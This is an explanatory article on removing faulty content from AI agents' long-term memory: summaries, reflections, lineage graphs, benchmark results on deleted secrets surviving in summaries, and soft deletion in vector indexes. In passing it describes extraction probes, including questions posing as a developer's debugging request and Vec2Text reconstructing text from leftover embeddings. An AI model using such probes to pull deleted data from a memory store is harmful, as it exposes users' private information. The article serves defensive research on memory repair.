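# Purging faulty agent content from summaries, reflections and vector embeddings

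## How agents build summaries, reflections and vectors from earlier notes

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, reading messages, calling tools such as a database lookup, and acting on the results. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so developers give many agents a long-term memory, a store of text outside the model. Before the model answers, the software searches that store and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt, the text the model reads. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes customer-support agents that carry a case across many sessions and operators, and coding assistants that retain a repository's conventions for weeks.

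Agents write much of their memory themselves. They take notes, condense the notes into summaries and draw general conclusions from the summaries, and the software indexes every text for search. If an agent runs for a while with a fault, such as a bad model update or a broken instruction, some of its notes will be wrong, and anything later written from them may be wrong too. Purging the memory means removing the faulty content and whatever it has influenced. Research on this is at an early stage. Ding and colleagues found that the literature deals more with accumulating and retrieving stored state than with recovering or giving it up. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, found little evidence in a pool of 683 papers on repairing content derived from a bad entry.

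A *source record* is an input the agent received and stored, such as a user's message, a tool result or a passage from a document. An *agent note* is an entry the agent wrote itself. A *derived object* is anything a later step made from earlier entries, such as a summary, an extracted fact or another note. The categories overlap, since a note that an agent writes after reading a summary is also a derived object.

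### The write loop

Mem0, for example, is an open-source memory layer that developers place between their application and the model. The application sends it the newest messages, typically a user's message and the agent's reply, and Mem0 adds older ones. Its hosted platform retrieves earlier messages from the same user or session, so a message saying only that "he" turned five can become a memory about a particular pet. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports from running the open-source version 2.2.1 that it gives the model the last ten messages. Even at this stage, a new memory can therefore carry content from a message other than the one that prompted it.

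The agent then searches for similar memories using embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text's meaning. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A *vector index* is a data structure for quickly finding the closest embeddings in a large collection.

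Mem0 then prompts a language model to write a list of new memories. According to the independent code review *Mem0* (2026), which covers the open-source code as of May 2026, the prompt contains a summary, the last messages, recently extracted memories, similar older memories, the new messages and the date. Mem0 drops duplicates from the list, computes an embedding for each remaining memory and stores the text and embedding. It also links memories that mention the same person, place or product.

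Retrieved memories feed into new ones, so that, as Ameur and colleagues put it, "memories are written from memories." Before the next model call, the application searches the memory store with the current question. Mem0's documentation describes a ranking that can combine embedding similarity, keyword matches and shared names, after which the application decides which results enter the prompt. The model answers with those memories in its prompt, and its answer goes back into Mem0 as a new message.

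Mem0 has changed how it handles conflicts between old and new memories, which matters for anyone cleaning up after a faulty agent. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which a second step compared each new fact with the ten most similar stored memories. The model then added the fact, updated an old memory, deleted a contradicted one, or did nothing. In April 2026, Mem0 replaced this with a single model call that only adds memories (*Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm*, 2026). The company said that overwriting and deleting sometimes destroyed information that mattered later. An application can still correct or delete a memory by explicit command, but this no longer happens automatically. According to Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*, the system instead relies on search ranking to favour current information.

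For ordinary use this looks like a good trade. But when a store contains errors, a correction sits beside the error instead of replacing it. Mem0's own results on BEAM, a benchmark of very long conversations, suggest that this is a weakness. At one million tokens of history, the system scored 35.7 on contradiction resolution, its lowest score in ten categories. BEAM does not test faulty agents, so the number is only indicative here. The same release also began to store the agent's statements "with equal weight" to the user's. Recall of what the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 98.2 on LongMemEval, another memory benchmark. Recall of a faulty agent's false statements presumably improved as much as recall of true ones.

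### Reflection in Generative Agents

Summaries and extracted facts mostly restate earlier notes, while a *reflection* is a general conclusion that the agent draws from several memories and stores as a new memory. The standard procedure for writing reflections comes from Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a small town of characters driven by a language model. Course material such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the design.

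Each character has a memory stream, a timestamped list of everything it has observed. To decide what to put in the prompt, the software scores every memory:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The agent first rescales each memory's recency, importance and relevance scores to run from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the memory was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding and that of the current situation.

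Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The software shows the model the 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions those records can answer. It then searches for memories relevant to each question, including earlier reflections. It numbers these memories and asks the model for five insights, each in the format "insight (because of 1, 5, 3)". One insight about a character named Klaus Mueller was that he is devoted to his gentrification research, and the model cited four memories as evidence. The software stores each insight in the memory stream with pointers to the memories it cites.

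Two features of this procedure affect purging. First, reflections return to the same stream as observations, so later reflections can build on them, and the paper's diagram shows a tree several levels deep. Second, the pointers make each reflection's ancestry traceable, but only partly, because the model picks which memories to cite and an uncited memory in its input may still have shaped the reflection. Mem0 records less of this ancestry. The code review *Mem0* found that the model may link a new memory to related old ones, but that no one could tell from the default records which passage of which message a fact came from.

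Good pointers to source records do not help if the agent does not follow them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave language models a limited budget for checking the sources behind inherited memories. The models often relied on an outdated constraint without opening the record that had withdrawn it.

### A refund error and its lineage graph

The following invented example is used throughout. An online shop has a support agent with long-term memory. The agent runs with a fault for two days, during which it writes three notes. The first, N1, gives the refund window as 90 days instead of 30. The other two are correct. A nightly job condenses all three notes into a summary, S, and a reflection step derives a rule of conduct, R, from S.

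The operator then notices the fault and rolls the agent back to its earlier, sound version, but the memory stays as it was. The sound agent starts work on a large order placed on 1 March, retrieves S, queries the shop's policy tool about approvals, and writes N4.

| Entry | Content | Writer | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | The refund window is 90 days (wrong) | Faulty agent | No source record supports it |
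| N2 | The customer prefers email | Faulty agent | The customer's message |
| N3 | Large orders need a manager's approval | Faulty agent | A result from the policy tool |
| S | Summary of N1, N2 and N3 | Nightly job | N1, N2, N3 |
| R | Offer late refunds to calm customers | Reflection step | S |
| N4 | This order needs a manager's approval; refund possible until 30 May (wrong) | Sound agent | S and a new result from the policy tool |

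A *lineage graph* records which entries each derived object was made from. Arrows run from N1, N2 and N3 to S, and from S to both R and N4. Another arrow runs from the policy tool's result to N4. The *descendants* of an entry are everything reachable from it along the arrows, so the descendants of N1 are S, R and N4. For a set Φ of entries, Ameur and colleagues write Cl(Φ) for the closure, which contains Φ and all descendants of its entries. In the refund case, Cl({N1}) = {N1, S, R, N4}. The vector index also holds an embedding of each of the six texts, and four of these embeddings encode N1 or one of its descendants.

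The strictest rule for what counts as an arrow, which Ameur and colleagues call the sound rule, makes every text in the writer's prompt a parent of what it writes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, instead have the agent's software log typed links while it runs, with labels such as cite, derive and consolidate. Both approaches would probably give the same graph in the refund case, because each writer read so little. They can differ a good deal in a real store, where every prompt contains a dozen retrieved memories.

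The error changes form as it moves down the graph. N1 and S both contain the number 90. In R, the false fact has become an instruction with no number in it. N4 contains an ordinary-looking date, and the 90 is apparent only to someone who counts the days from 1 March. A text search for "90 days" would therefore miss half of the affected entries. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of movement in general terms, from tool output to summary to workflow rule, and argue that content that was harmless in its original role can become unsafe when its role changes.

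N4 is the awkward entry because it mixes the wrong date with an approval rule that the policy tool confirms independently of N1. It also came from a sound agent, so an operator who deletes everything from the two faulty days will leave it in place.

### Three aims of a purge

"Purged" can mean at least three things, and much disagreement about methods comes down to which of them people have in mind.

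The most modest aim is that the entry is gone. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, define exact source-record deletion this way: the system removes the addressed record and its text, and leaves any earlier summary alone because the summary is a separate object. Deleting N1 meets this aim. S still contains the 90-day window, and the agent can still retrieve it. (In their main test with planted secrets, a single question brought the deleted text back in about two thirds of cases.)

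A stronger aim is to stop the agent from retrieving the content in any form. In the refund case, this means that S, R and N4, or at least their faulty parts, must also be removed from the searchable store. A copy can remain in an archive that no search covers.

The most demanding aim concerns behaviour: the agent should act like its never-exposed twin, the same agent as it would be had it never met the faulty content. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, give this a formal definition. Let X be the agent's state, which each new observation o advances by a fixed rule: X_t = F(X_{t−1}, o_t). Observations include user messages, tool results and memories placed in the prompt. Now run the same history with the unwanted content z cut out of the observation where it first appeared, and call the final state of that second run X_T^{−z}. A forgetting operation U is exact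 if

U(X_T, z) = X_T^{−z}.

If the model samples its answers at random, the definition requires only that the two agents' future behaviour differ by at most a small ε.

Deleting too much fails this test, just as deleting too little does. An agent that has lost S, R and N4 no longer offers late refunds, but it lacks the summary of N2 and N3 that its twin would have, and the twin's note on the 1 March order, which includes the approval rule. Yao and colleagues intend this, since the second run keeps every observation other than z unchanged.

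The definition needs some care when applied to a faulty agent rather than to leaked or injected text. It suits the sound agent that took over after the rollback, because that agent retrieved the 90-day figure from memory. It suits the faulty agent less well, because that agent produced the figure itself and might produce it again in a second run over the same clean messages. The twin therefore has to be a sound agent that worked through those two days.

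Wang and colleagues work directly on faulty memories, and their test cases include customer-support tools. They divide repair somewhat differently, into three levels: removing the diagnosed fault, deactivating unsupported downstream state, and preventing the failure from recurring when the agent uses the repaired store again. The first two levels closely match the first two aims. Recurrence is easier to observe than a twin's behaviour, but it is a narrower standard because an agent can avoid repeating one mistake and still differ from its twin in other ways.

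### Erasing a secret and removing an error

Many of the methods and tests in this field come from work on privacy, where a user might ask an agent to forget a door code or a home address. They also apply fairly well to errors, because a lineage graph has the same structure whatever the entries contain. The goals differ, however. Ameur and colleagues associate privacy with confidentiality, and error removal with integrity and availability.

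A secret has to be removed from every copy, including last night's backup, because someone might read it, whereas an error does harm only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues therefore quarantine some doubtful memories, keeping them for auditors but excluding them from retrieval. Quarantine would not be enough for a secret such as a door code, because the auditors could still read it. Goel and colleagues make the same distinction for trained models in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). They point out that bad training data need not stay private, and that removing it should improve a model on the affected subject, whereas removing sound but private data typically makes the model worse.

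Deleting a secret such as the door code finishes the job, but deleting an error can leave a gap. Customers will still ask how long they have to get a refund after the 90-day figure is gone, and a support agent with no figure in memory may guess. Even the never-exposed twin falls short if it never learned the refund window, because the shop wants an agent that answers 30. Wang and colleagues therefore rerun the step that produced a faulty memory, even when that step's own inputs were fine, so that a corrected memory takes its place.

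The other difference is how much the person ordering the purge knows. A user who wants an address forgotten can name it, but an operator who has found N1 cannot be sure that it was the only bad note from those two days. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that when someone has manipulated part of the training data and the developer has found only a sample of it, retraining on everything else is no longer the gold standard, because the rest may still contain manipulated items. A support agent's memory has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the faulty agent also wrote down a wrong delivery fee that nobody has noticed, a new summary that leaves out N1 will still include the fee.

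## Why errors survive when the original entries are deleted

S, R and N4 stay as they were if the shop's operator deletes only N1. Most memory systems offer little more than this kind of deletion, and many offer less. Ding and colleagues counted only 66 works that deal with forgetting, and the usual method is to lower a record's ranking over time, which leaves it in the store. Interfaces that let users delete a memory by hand remove the object they can see but not the summaries and embeddings made from it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in user profiles, where a claim about a user can stay active after the conversation behind it is gone.

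### Copies in summaries

The simplest route is copying, as when the nightly job carried the 90-day figure from N1 into S.

AfterDeleteBench, the benchmark by Saleh and colleagues, isolates this route with planted secrets. For each fictitious user, the researchers set up two agents with the same model, background records and settings. They sent one agent a message containing a secret code, let the software summarize the agent's memory, and then deleted the message. The other agent went through the same steps with a neutral message that didn't contain the code. The researchers then asked both agents "What is my {attribute}?" and counted only exact matches.

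Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the deleted code for 68% of 200 users. It gave the code for 64% of a second set of 200, built from templates and vocabulary that the researchers had held back. Agents that had never been exposed to the code gave it in none of the 400 cases, so the model was not guessing. When the memory contained only raw records and no summary, no codes were recovered after deletion.

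Qwen recovered about two thirds of the codes on average, but its success depended on whether any single record had stated the whole code. In three quarters of the cases, one had, and Qwen recovered 136 of 150 of those codes in the first set and 128 of 150 in the second. In the remaining quarter, separate records held parts of the code, and Qwen recovered none.

These figures are less surprising given that the software made the summaries by sorting the records and joining their texts word for word, and that the model then saw the whole remaining memory in its prompt. Showing it only the half that best matched the question lowered recovery slightly, to 66.5% and 59.5%. The experiment therefore shows that a surviving copy stays fully usable after the original is deleted, but it can't show how often a real summariser makes such a copy.

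A score of zero can also be misleading. Saleh and colleagues first asked for the answer inside a nested data structure, but their scoring program read a top-level field. Two other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, scored zero, although 77 and 78 of their 104 raw replies contained the code. Once the requested format matched the scoring program, they scored 72% and 75%, while Qwen's score fell from 70% to 62%. An operator who checks a purge with a script could easily mistake a formatting mismatch for a clean memory.

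Summarisers often copy details from the original entries, though how often depends on the model. Ameur and colleagues planted door codes and similar secrets in long conversations and had language models write memories from them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied the exact secret into a derived memory for 14 of 35 secrets. A 7-billion-parameter model, working on a larger set of conversations, did so for 60 of 71, and for 68 of 71 when it wrote from windows of four messages. A model that copies secrets more reliably presumably also preserves a wrong refund window more reliably.

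Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured what different kinds of deletion leave behind. They planted random tokens such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in user messages and had the memory system condense each session into key facts. After a deletion, they questioned the agent directly, indirectly and with prompts posing as a developer's debugging request. Their forgetting residue score is the share of tokens that the agent still reproduces word for word. They compute it separately for raw records and for summaries and report the worse of the two:

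FRS_worst = max(FRS_raw, FRS_summary)

| Deletion | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Original records only | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Original records, then new summaries of the affected sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Token removed from every record and summary | 0 | 0 |
| Token replaced by a redaction marker everywhere | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the original records made no measurable difference to what the summaries still held. The agent could reproduce only about a fifth of the tokens even before any deletion, because the summariser had dropped the rest, so the second row does not show deletion succeeding four times in five. The deletion test used only 50 conversations, so small differences between the models are not meaningful.

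The third row has changed since the study first appeared. In an earlier abstract, Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported that only a complete purge or redaction reached zero, which implied that writing new summaries left something behind. Their July 2026 revision, which supersedes the abstract, reports zero for new summaries too. However, those summaries came from text that no longer contained the token. If the nightly job rewrote S with R still in its prompt, the new summary could pick up the error again.

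### Paraphrase and merging

R shares no phrase with N1 beyond the word "refund". Ameur and colleagues' small writer did something similar. For 22 of the 35 secrets, a derived memory mentioned the topic, such as the existence of a door code, and in eight of those 22 cases it left out the secret itself. Revealing only the topic is a minor leak, but paraphrasing an error may do more damage than copying it. R changes how the agent treats every unhappy customer, whereas the 90-day figure matters only when someone asks about dates.

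Merging creates a different problem. The nightly job might have written S as one sentence: "Prefers email, has 90 days for refunds, and needs a manager's approval for large orders." Deleting the sentence would also remove two correct facts, while keeping it would preserve the error about refunds. To remove only the refund claim, the operator would need to know which words came from N1. N4 poses the same problem.

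Merging also hides where content came from. In one variant of their test, Ameur and colleagues recorded only the three items in the writer's prompt with the closest embeddings as a memory's parents. They then deleted each secret and its recorded descendants. No secret survived word for word, but the topics of three did, because the model had merged those secrets into summaries whose embeddings were closer to other items.

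### Recombining the parts

If the operator deletes N1, S and R but leaves N4, the number 90 no longer appears anywhere in memory. But an agent looking for precedents can still recover it by subtracting the date in the order record (1 March) from the date in N4 (30 May).

Saleh and colleagues tested this with codes made of a region, a word and a number. They stored the three parts in separate labelled records, gave the model the rule for joining them, and checked that the complete code appeared nowhere in memory. Across three models and two test sets, the agents reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes, while agents never exposed to the material reconstructed none. When the number was missing from memory, no agent produced a full code, though most still gave the region and the word. In the earlier cases with separated parts, where agents recovered nothing, there was no explicit joining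 rule. This suggests that separated parts are dangerous mainly when the agent knows how they fit together, as it does with dates.

*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test in ordinary language. It places 456 secrets in 15 fictional conversations of about 2,900 messages each. Each secret has at least one message that states it outright and about eight others that imply it only in combination. For example, one secret is that a company hired a firm owned by the wife of its finance chief. The supporting messages separately establish the hiring, the ownership, the marriage and the husband's job.

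The researchers deleted the disclosing message and everything derived from it, then asked a multiple-choice question in two ways. When the agent had to search for the evidence itself, its success rate fell by 12 to 50 percentage points. When the researchers gave the model every surviving message or memory relevant to the secret, it still answered 85–99% of the questions. They then had a language model look at twenty messages the search had found and choose ten more to delete. After that, 39–76% of the secrets could still be recovered from the surviving evidence.

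Ten deletions were more than enough in principle, since breaking every derivation of a secret took three well-chosen deletions on average and never more than five. Secrets survived mainly because the search had found only about half of the relevant messages. Content can outlive its entry even in a store without derived objects. Two of the five memory designs stored raw messages and wrote no summaries, yet 41–64% of the secrets in them survived the second round.

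This result only partly applies to errors. Zhang and colleagues wrote evidence that supports each secret independently of the message disclosing it, which is realistic because a true fact leaves traces in other true records. A false refund window has no such support in the shop's genuine policy records. Its traces are the descendants of N1 and whatever else the faulty agent did in those two days, such as approving a refund on day 74 and logging it as routine. These traces can be numerous, but they come from fewer places than those of a true fact.

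### Later notes and write-back

Once a later note incorporates an error, deleting the original entry does not remove the error. N4 took its date from S. If the operator deletes S, any pointer from N4 to S breaks, but the date is still in the text of N4, which the agent reads. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports the same effect in ordinary chat histories, where information from a deleted user prompt remains in the later model responses that depended on it.

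In *write-back*, the agent reads a residue and stores it as something new. Suppose a customer asks about refunds the day after the operator deleted N1. The agent retrieves S and answers "90 days", and the memory layer saves the answer as a new note, N5. A correctly working agent wrote N5 after both the fault and the clean-up, and nothing connects the note to N1 unless the software recorded that S was in the prompt. N5 remains even if the operator removes S a week later.

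To measure the effect of saving such an answer to memory, Saleh and colleagues took agents that had just revealed a deleted code and continued each one twice, once with the answer saved and once without. They then asked again in a new session with no record of the earlier exchange.

| Model and test set | Code recalled without the write | Code recalled with the write |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first set | 64 of 76 | 76 of 76 |
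| Qwen, second set | 58 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Mistral, first set | 72 of 74 | 72 of 74 |
| Mistral, second set | 52 of 56 | 56 of 56 |
| Phi-3, first set | 78 of 78 | 77 of 78 |
| Phi-3, second set | 68 of 74 | 64 of 74 |

Only Qwen shows a clear gain. Most of Phi-3's loss in the second set seems to come from how it formatted its answers. The summary stayed in memory throughout and already supplied the code in most sessions, so there was little room for improvement. Write-back should matter most after someone removes the summary, when the new note is the only copy left.

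Saleh and colleagues also tried two defences on Qwen. The first was a filter that compared every proposed memory, character for character, with the deleted secret. It stopped every write-back, yet the agent still produced the code in new sessions for 68% of users in the first set and 64% in the second, because the filter does nothing about existing summaries. (It would not have recognised "until 30 May" either.)

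The second defence was removal by recorded lineage. The software looked up every summary made from the deleted record, discarded it and built a new one from the surviving records. Recovery fell to zero, and the same procedure also reached zero for the separated codes on all three models. This result is encouraging but close to guaranteed, because the benchmark is designed to record every summary's sources completely, and a summary that merely joins texts cannot carry content from anywhere else. Saleh and colleagues call it "an idealized structural upper bound". A real agent's log may have no arrow from S to N5, in which case the method would not reach N5.

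### How agents repeat what they retrieve

Errors also spread because agents imitate what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using agents that store finished tasks with their solutions and later retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000), and one classified attacks on networked devices (1,200). Most runs used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers started each agent with 100 or 180 examples and compared four rules for adding more. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

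| What goes into memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every finished task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made no real difference for the third. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call *experience-following*: the more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. Their plots of this relationship use running averages, which may rise together just because the memory fills up, so the correlation is not strong evidence by itself.

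In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers ran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the examples had been reducing it. The gap between the two versions widened during the run when the memory stored everything, or everything that a language model approved. With the strict check, the gap narrowed and had closed after roughly 2,000 tasks. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the initial driving examples and stored nothing new, and performance still dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

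In the shop, an agent that retrieves a case in which a colleague approved a refund on day 74 will tend to approve the next similar refund. If the software saves that decision too, there are now two bad examples, and deleting N1 affects neither of them.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a form of deletion that needs no lineage. Their software dropped an entry once the agent had retrieved it about five times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. Combined with the strict check, this raised accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65% on health records and from 63.33% to 67.67% on network attacks. In the version published in 2026, they call the results of later tasks "free quality labels" for stored memories. This method could remove N4 or N5 because of poor results, even if nobody knew that they descend from N1. But each bad entry has to mislead the agent several times first, and the method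 needs a dependable judge. With a language model as the judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.67% to 53.08%.

### Which findings about secrets apply to errors

None of these studies deletes a false note and then counts how often the agent acts on what is left. Xiong and colleagues come closest, since their agents made real mistakes, but they did not trace any single mistake through the texts later written from it. The other studies planted secrets. Their central finding is that deleting an entry leaves the texts written from it unchanged. This does not depend on whether the entry is true, so there is little reason to doubt that it holds for errors.

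The residue of one fifth probably understates how often an incorrect rule about refunds survives, because summarisers tend to drop random codes and keep meaning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues separated facts that require an exact string from facts that a paraphrase can convey. As Gemma's summaries grew shorter, recall of the exact strings fell from about 0.40 to 0.32, while recall of the paraphrasable facts stayed at roughly 0.43. A rule about refunds is mostly the second kind. Exact-match scoring would also miss it in the form of R.

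Purging is also easier to test for secrets than for errors. An agent that never saw a random code has practically no chance of guessing it, but a support agent that never saw the error might still say "90 days", because some shops do allow that. One wrong answer therefore does not prove that a purge failed, and an operator has to compare how often the purged agent and the never-exposed agent give it.

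Zhang and colleagues measured recovery from all the surviving evidence, which matters more for secrets, and recovery through the agent's own search, which matters more for errors. After the ten extra deletions, recovery was 39–76% from all the surviving evidence and 4–33% through search. An error that the search rarely reaches does little harm until a new kind of question brings it up.

An operator can also find errors by checking stored content against outside documents. For example, software can compare S and N4 with the shop's published policy, which still gives 30 days. This method doesn't work for secrets, because no outside document shows that a door code should be absent.

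## What deletion leaves behind in vector indexes and storage

Suppose the shop's operator has found all four affected entries, N1, S, R and N4, and has deleted or corrected their texts. Their embeddings may remain in the vector index, and history files and backups may hold more copies. Most vector databases hide a deleted vector from search results but keep it stored. A stored vector usually matters much less if it encodes an error than if it encodes a secret, because the agent acts only on what a search returns. The exceptions are old vectors that still affect searches and hidden entries that reappear.

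### How a graph index searches

The simplest way to find the closest embeddings is to compare the question's vector with every stored vector, but this takes too long in a large collection. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduces HNSW, an index that avoids this by linking each vector to a limited number of its neighbours. HNSW is now the usual index in vector databases.

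An HNSW index has several layers. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a smaller random subset, so links there span longer distances. A search starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer. It moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the query and repeats this until no neighbour is closer, then drops down a layer and continues from the same vector. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and follows their links until no unexplored candidate could improve the list. The search can miss some of the true nearest neighbours, and *recall* is the share of them that it finds.

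To insert a vector, the index searches for its neighbours, links it to some of them in both directions, and removes links from any neighbour that now has too many. It skips a candidate that lies closer to an already linked neighbour than to the new vector, because a search can reach the candidate through that neighbour.

Keeping so few links makes deletion difficult. Suppose note A links to note B and B links to note C, and the index never linked A to C because B lay between them. If B is faulty and is deleted along with its links, a search that arrives at A may never reach C, although C is still stored and correct.

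To repair the damage, the software has to find every vector that links to B. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT* that each vector's record lists only its outgoing links, so the software must either scan the graph or run extra searches. On a benchmark of ten million vectors, three existing methods took between 2 and 14 times as long to delete a vector as to insert one. Wu and colleagues' own method repairs the links around the gap and takes nearly the same time to delete a vector as to insert one, so hiding vectors is convenient but not technically necessary.

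### Soft deletion and later rebuilding

Soft deletion avoids the repair by leaving the vector in the graph. Searches can still pass through it, but the software drops it from the results. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes this, combined with an occasional rebuild of the whole index, as the industry standard. The documentation for a version of hnswlib, a common HNSW library, lists one function that marks an entry as deleted and another that removes the mark.

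Qdrant, Mem0's default vector database, also starts by marking points as deleted. A background process later copies a segment's surviving points into a new segment and discards the rest. In an example configuration from Qdrant's documentation, this process starts once a fifth of a segment's vectors are deleted. A purge is often much smaller than that. Deleting four faulty memories from a segment of 1,000 would fall 196 deletions short of the threshold, so their vectors could stay on disk for a long time.

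Soft deletion can also make searches worse. In *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) repeatedly replaced batches of vectors in an index of 500,000. Hiding the old vectors was fastest but gave the worst searches afterwards, while rebuilding the index gave the best. In one test, they replaced a fifth of the index at a time and required the true nearest neighbour to be among the top ten results for 84% of queries. They could hide only one batch before they had to rebuild to meet that target.

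By contrast, *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors* reports that hidden vectors preserve recall and mainly slow the search down. The difference probably comes from how hidden vectors are filtered out. Yamashita and colleagues removed them from a finished result list, which can leave the list short or empty. Software that keeps searching until it has enough live results avoids this. An operator is unlikely to notice either effect after deleting a few dozen notes out of many thousands, but might after deleting two days of notes from a month-old store.

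### Leftover, stale and blended vectors

A purge can leave three kinds of bad vector in an index, and they need different repairs.

A *leftover vector* belongs to a text that the operator has deleted. The agent cannot retrieve the vector as long as it stays marked as deleted, and rebuilding the index removes it.

A *stale vector* belongs to a text that the operator has corrected without embedding it again. The software searches by vector but puts the text in the prompt, so a stale vector can bring up the corrected text for the wrong queries. Suppose the operator rewrites R as "Refer angry customers to a supervisor" and keeps the old vector. The agent will retrieve the new rule when someone asks about late refunds, and may miss it when someone asks for a supervisor. Changing 90 to 30 in S would probably move the vector very little, so keeping the old one would do almost no harm. Stale text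 is worse, because the agent may go on reading the old sentence. This can happen when the operator corrects only the main database, since many vector databases keep their own copy of the text next to the vector.

A *blended vector* belongs to a summary that mixes faulty and sound content, such as S. To see the problem in numbers, let the first coordinate stand for refunds and the second for everything else, and give N1 the vector (1, 0) and N2 and N3 the vector (0, 1). If the vector of S were their mean, it would be

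m = ((1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1)) / 3 = (1/3, 2/3).

A question purely about refunds, (1, 0), would match S with a cosine similarity of 0.45. A question about the sound content, (0, 1), would match with 0.89. The operator could remove N1 exactly:

(3m − (1, 0)) / 2 = (0, 1).

The similarities would then be 0 and 1, as if N1 had never been in the summary.

This subtraction does not work on real embeddings. Many systems rescale every vector to length 1, which turns m into (0.45, 0.89). The same subtraction then gives about (0.17, 1.34), which still has a similarity of 0.13 to the refund question. The bigger obstacle is the text encoder, the neural network that computes the embedding. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) used an encoder that averages one vector per word or word fragment, which resembles the example above. But such a network computes each of those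 vectors from the whole text, so the words of N2 get different vectors when N1 is beside them, and no fixed part of the average belongs to N1.

The operator therefore has to clean the text of S and embed it again. In most graph indexes, as Wu and colleagues note, replacing a vector means deleting the old one and inserting the new one. Rebuilding the index alone does not help, because it reuses the stored vectors, including stale and blended ones. The operator can easily find stale vectors by running every stored text through the same encoder again and comparing the result with the stored vector. A similarity clearly below 1 means the text has changed since it was last embedded.

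### Whether hidden vectors still influence searches

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested how much of a deleted vector survives. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts in ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted records, but its index file still contained all 500 vectors, practically identical to the originals. FAISS, a search library, offers no way to remove vectors from the type of HNSW index the researchers used. Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This suggests that Weaviate also keeps the vectors, although the researchers could not read its file format to check.

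They then used Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs text from embeddings. In 98 biographies of living people, it recovered about a quarter of the personal names. On real intensive-care notes, it recovered almost nothing until the researchers trained it on medical text. But an agent doesn't read index files or invert embeddings, so a readable leftover of N1 doesn't affect what the agent tells customers.

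It would be more worrying if hidden vectors affected live searches. In a smaller test, Chakraborttii and colleagues compared an index in which they had hidden 50 vectors with one from which they had removed them. Searches in the first index still passed through the hidden vectors, and 95% of the result sets differed between the two. However, the researchers placed every query very close to a deleted vector, which would normally have ranked first. If the software drops that vector from a finished list, the list is one entry short, while the clean index returns another vector in its place. Nearly every result set could then differ even if the hidden vectors did not affect the order of the others. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors* also notes that hiding a vector leaves the graph intact, so a search takes the same path as before the deletion.

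In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a deleted record continues to affect search results even though no search returns it. They first confirmed that ordinary deletion works. In 270 trials across five vector databases and libraries, no deleted record appeared among the top forty results. They then stored 500 invented health records in ChromaDB, deleted the record that best matched a query, and measured how far the average of the top five vectors moved. The median shift was 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five.

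The measurement does not support the claim. Mukkuzhi and colleagues define erasure as complete when the index behaves as if it had never contained the record, but they compared the results after deletion with those from before it, which included the record. Removing the record has to move the average. If one of five vectors changes, the average moves by a fifth of the distance between the old vector and its replacement. A shift of 0.1522 therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.76, or a cosine similarity of 0.71 for vectors of length 1. A search that compared the query with every record would produce the same shift if the sixth-best record were that similar to the deleted one.

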